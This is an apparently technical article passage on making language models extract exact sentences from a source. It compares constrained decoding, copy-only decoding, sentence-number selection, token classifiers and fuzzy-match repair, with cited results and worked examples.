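Commercial services often support constrained decoding only for JSON. Of the three companies' online services used in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), only OpenAI's allowed it for other formats. A developer who wants to enforce a tagged copy of the input will usually need a model whose token probabilities they can access.

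Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, distinguish format constraints from validity constraints, which also restrict the values. A useful validity constraint for extraction is that each item must be a sentence from the source. Geng and colleagues list such a grammar among possible applications. Under this constraint, an item extracted from the Larkford passage could begin only with "Larkford", "The", "About", "Cars" or "A". After "The council", the next word could only be "published" or "should".

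This grammar rules out altered and invented sentences, but it doesn't prevent loops, because the model can output the same sentence any number of times. To prevent them, the software would also have to remove each sentence from the options once the model had copied it as many times as it appears in the source.

The same constraint can turn a paraphrase of the right sentence into an exact copy of the wrong one. Suppose the unconstrained model would have written "A trial should come first", a paraphrase of sentence 7. The software permits "A" because sentence 6 begins with it. After that, it permits only the rest of sentence 6, "primary school stands at the northern end of the street", so the output is verbatim but isn't a claim.

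Blocking works one token at a time, without accounting for what can follow. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits and gives all 32 strings the same probability. The grammar allows only 0s after an initial 0, which leaves 17 valid strings (00000 and the 16 that start with 1). Each should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only 0s.

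*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model, having written $y$, would go on to complete a valid output. The next token $v$ should then have the probability

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = P(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(y_{<t}v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

In the Larkford example, suppose "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "The" 0.3, and the model would go on to produce a valid list 1% of the time after "A" and 50% of the time after "The". Multiplying these gives 0.006 for "A" and 0.15 for "The". "The" should therefore be 25 times as probable as "A", but simple blocking leaves "A" twice as probable as "The".

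Calculating $h$ exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) approximates the correct probabilities with a random process that gets steadily closer to them the longer it runs. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work well under the grammar. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the scores of constrained greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation when the model is used. A tagged copy should suffer less from the problem because every permitted path contains the same words.

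Constrained output can also come back empty. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one, which was consistently the empty string in two of the three tasks that Geng and colleagues tried. A long answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be lower than the probability of ending immediately. If the end-of-sequence token starts with a probability of 0.01 and each of 30 answer tokens has 0.8, the full answer's probability is about 0.001, and beam search returns the empty answer. In extraction, this would look as if the passage contained no claims. A stronger correction for length solved the problem in their tests.

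### Whether format limits reduce accuracy

Much of the doubt about constrained output comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. One task was to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on it in JSON mode, where every response gave the answer before the reasoning. In classification, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

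Output that can't be parsed probably explains some of the lost accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of a set of school maths problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. They report elsewhere in the paper that 60% of its JSON answers to these problems could not be parsed. Constrained decoding, which the comparison didn't use, is designed to prevent such parsing failures.

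In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objects that the structured and unstructured tests used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt reran three tasks with Llama-3-8B and better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on all three (0.78 against 0.77, 0.77 against 0.73, and 0.44 against 0.41). The second result is for the last-letter task, which has 150 questions, so the gap is about six answers. Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software. The criticism of the prompts is stronger than the evidence that constraints help.

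Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constraint can't lower the probability of the correct answer $y^*$, provided that it permits that answer and that the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ of the correct answer. Then

$$P_C(y^* \mid x) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(y^* \mid x)$$

The inequality holds because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. In the tagged copy above, the three values are 0.42, 0.85 and 0.30, so blocking tokens at those three points makes the correct output about nine times as probable. Constraints are equally safe with greedy decoding, because if the most probable token is permitted, it is still the most probable after the others are blocked. In tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompt and format, and validity constraints improved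 results by up to 17.4%.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless measured a small loss. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Their scoring may account for the difference, because they still tried to recover the answer from an output in the wrong format, whereas such an output counts as wrong in the proof. Their models also reasoned inside the constrained output, while the proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed.

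The effect of a constraint on extraction scores also depends on how the output is scored. A correct constraint can't lower the score if only an exact copy counts, but it does if a lenient scorer would accept "A trial should come first" for sentence 7 and the constraint forces the model into sentence 6. Most of the recent commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no points when the prompt requested a format, though GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when OpenAI's service enforced XML. For the open models, most of the loss disappeared if the model answered freely first and formatted its answer afterwards. An extractor could likewise generate unconstrained text about which sentences are claims before the constrained copy begins.

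### Copy-only decoding on contracts, code and random keys

A constraint that limits a model to text from the source must still let it start and stop copying in the right places. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to copy contract clauses into JSON, quote passages from scientific articles, explain and reproduce code, and copy random strings that resembled security keys. One method simply blocked continuations that didn't match the source. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the three models.

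| Method | Contracts | Science | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Blocking text that doesn't match the source | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

Blocking text that isn't in the source helped with code but made almost no difference to the scientific passages or keys. Many errors were about where a quotation ended, and blocking can't prevent these because a model that copies one sentence too many, or stops after the first of two, has still written only source text. Blocking failed every time on the contracts. The clauses had to go inside JSON strings, where a line break is written as the two characters `\n`, which don't occur in the contract, so they were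 probably blocked.

CopyGen, the researchers' own method, adds small trained networks to an otherwise unchanged model. Once at least five tokens of the output match a stretch of the source, one network decides whether to copy and another estimates how far. The software then checks the proposed text token by token. For a source token $x_j$ it calculates the margin

$$\Delta = u_{x_j} - \max_{v \ne x_j} u_v$$

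where $u$ is the model's score for a token. The margin is positive if the source token would win under greedy decoding. Correctly copied tokens usually had large margins, while errors clustered near zero. A third network adds a correction of up to 8 in either direction, and the software accepts tokens until the corrected margin is no longer positive. In one case, the unaided model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key because the margin had dipped just below zero, and the correction restored the capital letter.

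CopyGen achieves these gains without a hard guarantee. It can still reject a correct source token, and when it was trained only on the other realistic tasks, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's results on contracts.

Ordinary fine-tuning did far more, raising the average from 51.9% to 91.3% after one pass through 658 to 2,250 examples per task. This is strong evidence that training on exact extracts teaches models to copy. CopyGen then added 3.9 points, but nearly all of that came from the random-key task. On the other three tasks together, it added only 0.4 points. CopyGen therefore offers a fine-tuned model little extra accuracy on contracts and articles, but it made generation nearly four times as fast on contracts and more than six times as fast on articles.

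### Returning numbers instead of sentences

If each sentence in the input has a number, the model can return the numbers of the sentences to extract, such as "2, 5, 7", and ordinary software can copy the text. The model can then make mistakes only in the numbers it returns.

| Model's output | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | Fetches three sentences | Correct |
| 2, 5, 5 | Removes the repeated number | Correct wording, sentence 7 missing |
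| 2, 5, 9 | Rejects 9, since there are eight sentences | Visible error |
| 2, 5, 8 | Fetches three sentences | "The meeting begins at seven in the town hall" appears as a claim |

If a model selects sentences by number and outputs 8 instead of 7, the software quotes the wrong sentence exactly and detects no error. If the model copies the sentence instead and gets one word wrong, the other words usually still identify the source sentence.

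*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) gave six OpenAI and Google models a transcript of about 2,800 sentences from the US Congress and a quotation to find in it. The models had to return the times at which the quotation began and ended. When the transcript was in JSON and came before the quotation, 12% to 16% of the answers were off by exactly one sentence. Software looking up those times would still have found a real passage from the debate. Putting the quotation first, and each sentence before its times, reduced the share of these errors to about 5%.

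A developer can recover some of the lost redundancy by having the model write each number with the first few words of its sentence, such as "7: The council should". If the words don't match the sentence with that number, the software rejects the item. Two words would not be enough here, because sentence 4 also begins with "The council". This check catches numbering errors, but not cases where the model misclassifies sentence 8 as a claim.

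Constrained decoding works well with numbers because the rules are simple. The software can permit only the numbers 1 to 8 and require each to be higher than the one before, so the list can't contain duplicates, loops or a justification. The model can still choose badly, as did the models in *LaMSUM* that returned every odd or every even number.

### A small classifier against much larger models

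A token classifier also avoids copying, because it only marks parts of the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a classifier chooses text as well as a generative model, using 100 pairs of a search query and a passage from a language-processing paper. Human annotators marked relevant text in 47 of the passages and none in the other 53. The scores measure how closely the words a system selected match those the annotators marked.

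| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT classifier, 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |

The classifier performed best mainly because it extracted nothing from irrelevant passages. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100, while Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, returned nothing for only 35. The generative models found more of the relevant text but also added a lot of irrelevant text.

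The small classifier outperformed Qwen even though Qwen had produced its training labels, about 21,000 after filtering. This is encouraging for developers who lack human annotations. However, the evaluation used only 100 pairs built from 20 synthetic queries, and the researchers annotated them themselves without measuring how well they agreed. They also compared several classifier settings on the same pairs, which may have raised its score slightly.

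The classifier was less reliable at choosing boundaries, and even an exact fragment can mislead if it starts or ends in the wrong place. It tended to mark scattered fragments, so the software dropped any shorter than 10 characters and joined those with small gaps between them. Only 27% of its final extracts lay entirely within text that the annotators had marked, compared with 53% for GLM-5.

The result was reversed on persuasive essays, where Llama-3 scored well above DeBERTa-v3 even under the less favourable scoring rule. Differences in training probably explain much of the conflict. Recski and colleagues gave their generative models only instructions, whereas Elguendouze and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. The essay classifiers were trained on a corpus of 402 essays and processed at most 512 tokens at a time, while the ModernBERT classifier was trained on thousands of passages and could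 process 8,192 tokens. Neither study compares a fine-tuned generative model with a classifier that had similar advantages. If there is plenty of labelled text, or a good model to produce it, a classifier is worth trying first because it can't add, alter or repeat anything.

### Repairing the output afterwards

Repair works with any model, including one available only through a company's online service. The software first searches the source for each extracted line. If there is no exact match, it calculates the line's similarity to every source sentence and replaces the line with the closest sentence if the score exceeds a threshold. It rejects any remaining lines or runs the model again. With the Ratcliff/Obershelp score and a threshold of 90%, the faulty Larkford answer changes as follows.

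| Line | Closest source sentence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A: The closure would ruin the shops… | Sentence 2, 100% | Keep |
| B: The closure would ruin the shops… | Sentence 2, 100% | Delete as a surplus copy |
| C: Cars make the street too risky… | Sentence 5, 92% | Replace with sentence 5 |
| D: Residents of nearby streets… | None above 90% | Reject |
| E: I selected these sentences… | None above 90% | Reject |

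The repaired answer contains sentences 2 and 5 verbatim. Sentence 7 is still missing because the software can't restore a claim the model never wrote.

No similarity threshold can accept every harmless change and reject every harmful one. Line C has a harmless change and scores 92%, but removing "not" from "The council should not close the street" reverses its meaning and scores 95%, so any threshold that accepts line C also accepts the reversal.

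For this reason, the software should replace a near match with the source's wording instead of accepting it. This restores the missing "not", but the model may have chosen the sentence because of its altered meaning. If the task was to list arguments for closing the street, the list would then contain an exact quotation from an opponent. To flag such cases, the software can compare the two versions word by word and send any difference in a negation, number or name to a person.

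More sophisticated matching also has trouble with contradictions. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a model to predict each word of an output from the source and to treat words it couldn't predict as hallucinated. In a manual check, it misjudged 12 of 71 words that had no basis in the source and 32 of 41 that contradicted it. The outputs were summaries and answers, which normally reword the source, so comparing supposed quotations should be easier. Still, a word that contradicts the source often appears among words that match it exactly.

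Fuzzy matching can also lose part of a stitched sentence, an error GPT-5 has produced. The Larkford example joins sentence 2 to part of sentence 5. It is about 73% similar to sentence 2, so a 90% threshold rejects it. But some fuzzy-matching formulas compare the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one. They give 98%, so the software would replace the line with sentence 2 and silently lose the claim about children. It is better to find where each part of the line came from and, if the parts lie in separate places, return them as separate quotations or reject the line.

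Fuzzy matching can also narrow the search before a model makes the final decision. McCammon searched a speech-recognition transcript for quotations from the official Congressional Record. The wording could differ, with "U.S." in one and "United States" in the other. The tests used artificially altered quotations. RapidFuzz, a library for comparing strings, first found a short section that resembled the quotation, and a language model then located the exact sentences in it. This raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points over giving the model the whole transcript, depending on the model and setting. It also halved the waiting time and reduced the cost of each correct answer from about 5.5 cents to 0.5 cents. For quotations that were already verbatim, McCammon recommends an ordinary text search without a model.

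A repair system also has to recognise when a quotation isn't in the source. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95% to 100% of quotations that were absent from the transcript. Even so, a system that handles thousands of invented quotations could attach some of them to real passages.

Retrying helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. Greedy decoding will normally produce the same faulty line again, so the developer has to change the prompt or the temperature. Three attempts would cut a 10% failure rate to 0.1% if each attempt failed independently, but would not reduce it at all if the same passages failed every time. Real collections contain both kinds of failure, and discarding the passages that keep failing inflates the scores for the rest. It is usually better to retry only the rejected line, or to request a sentence number for it, and to record whatever still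 fails.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

Wrong selection is the hardest failure to prevent, and only methods that change how the model chooses can reduce it.

| Remedy | Unrequested text | Repetition | Content not in the input | Wrong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer delimiters | Removes text outside the markers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Repetition penalty | No reliable effect | Ends some loops | Can cause it by changing copied words | Can cause missing items |
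| Fine-tuning on exact extracts | Usually reduces it | Mixed results | Usually reduces it | Often reduces it |
| Constraint to valid JSON | Prevents it outside the JSON, not inside a text field | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Constraint to the next source token or a tag | Prevents it | Prevents it if the rules forbid empty tags | Prevents it | No reliable effect |
| Constraint to whole source sentences | Prevents it | Prevents it if the software removes used sentences | Prevents it | Can turn a paraphrase into the wrong sentence |
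| Sentence numbers | Prevents it if the software permits only numbers | Software can remove duplicates | Prevents it | Makes it harder to notice |
| Token classifier | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Depends on the training data |
| Search, replacement and rejection | Removes lines with no match | Removes surplus copies but can't restore missing items | Restores near matches and removes most inventions | Can hide it behind exact wording |
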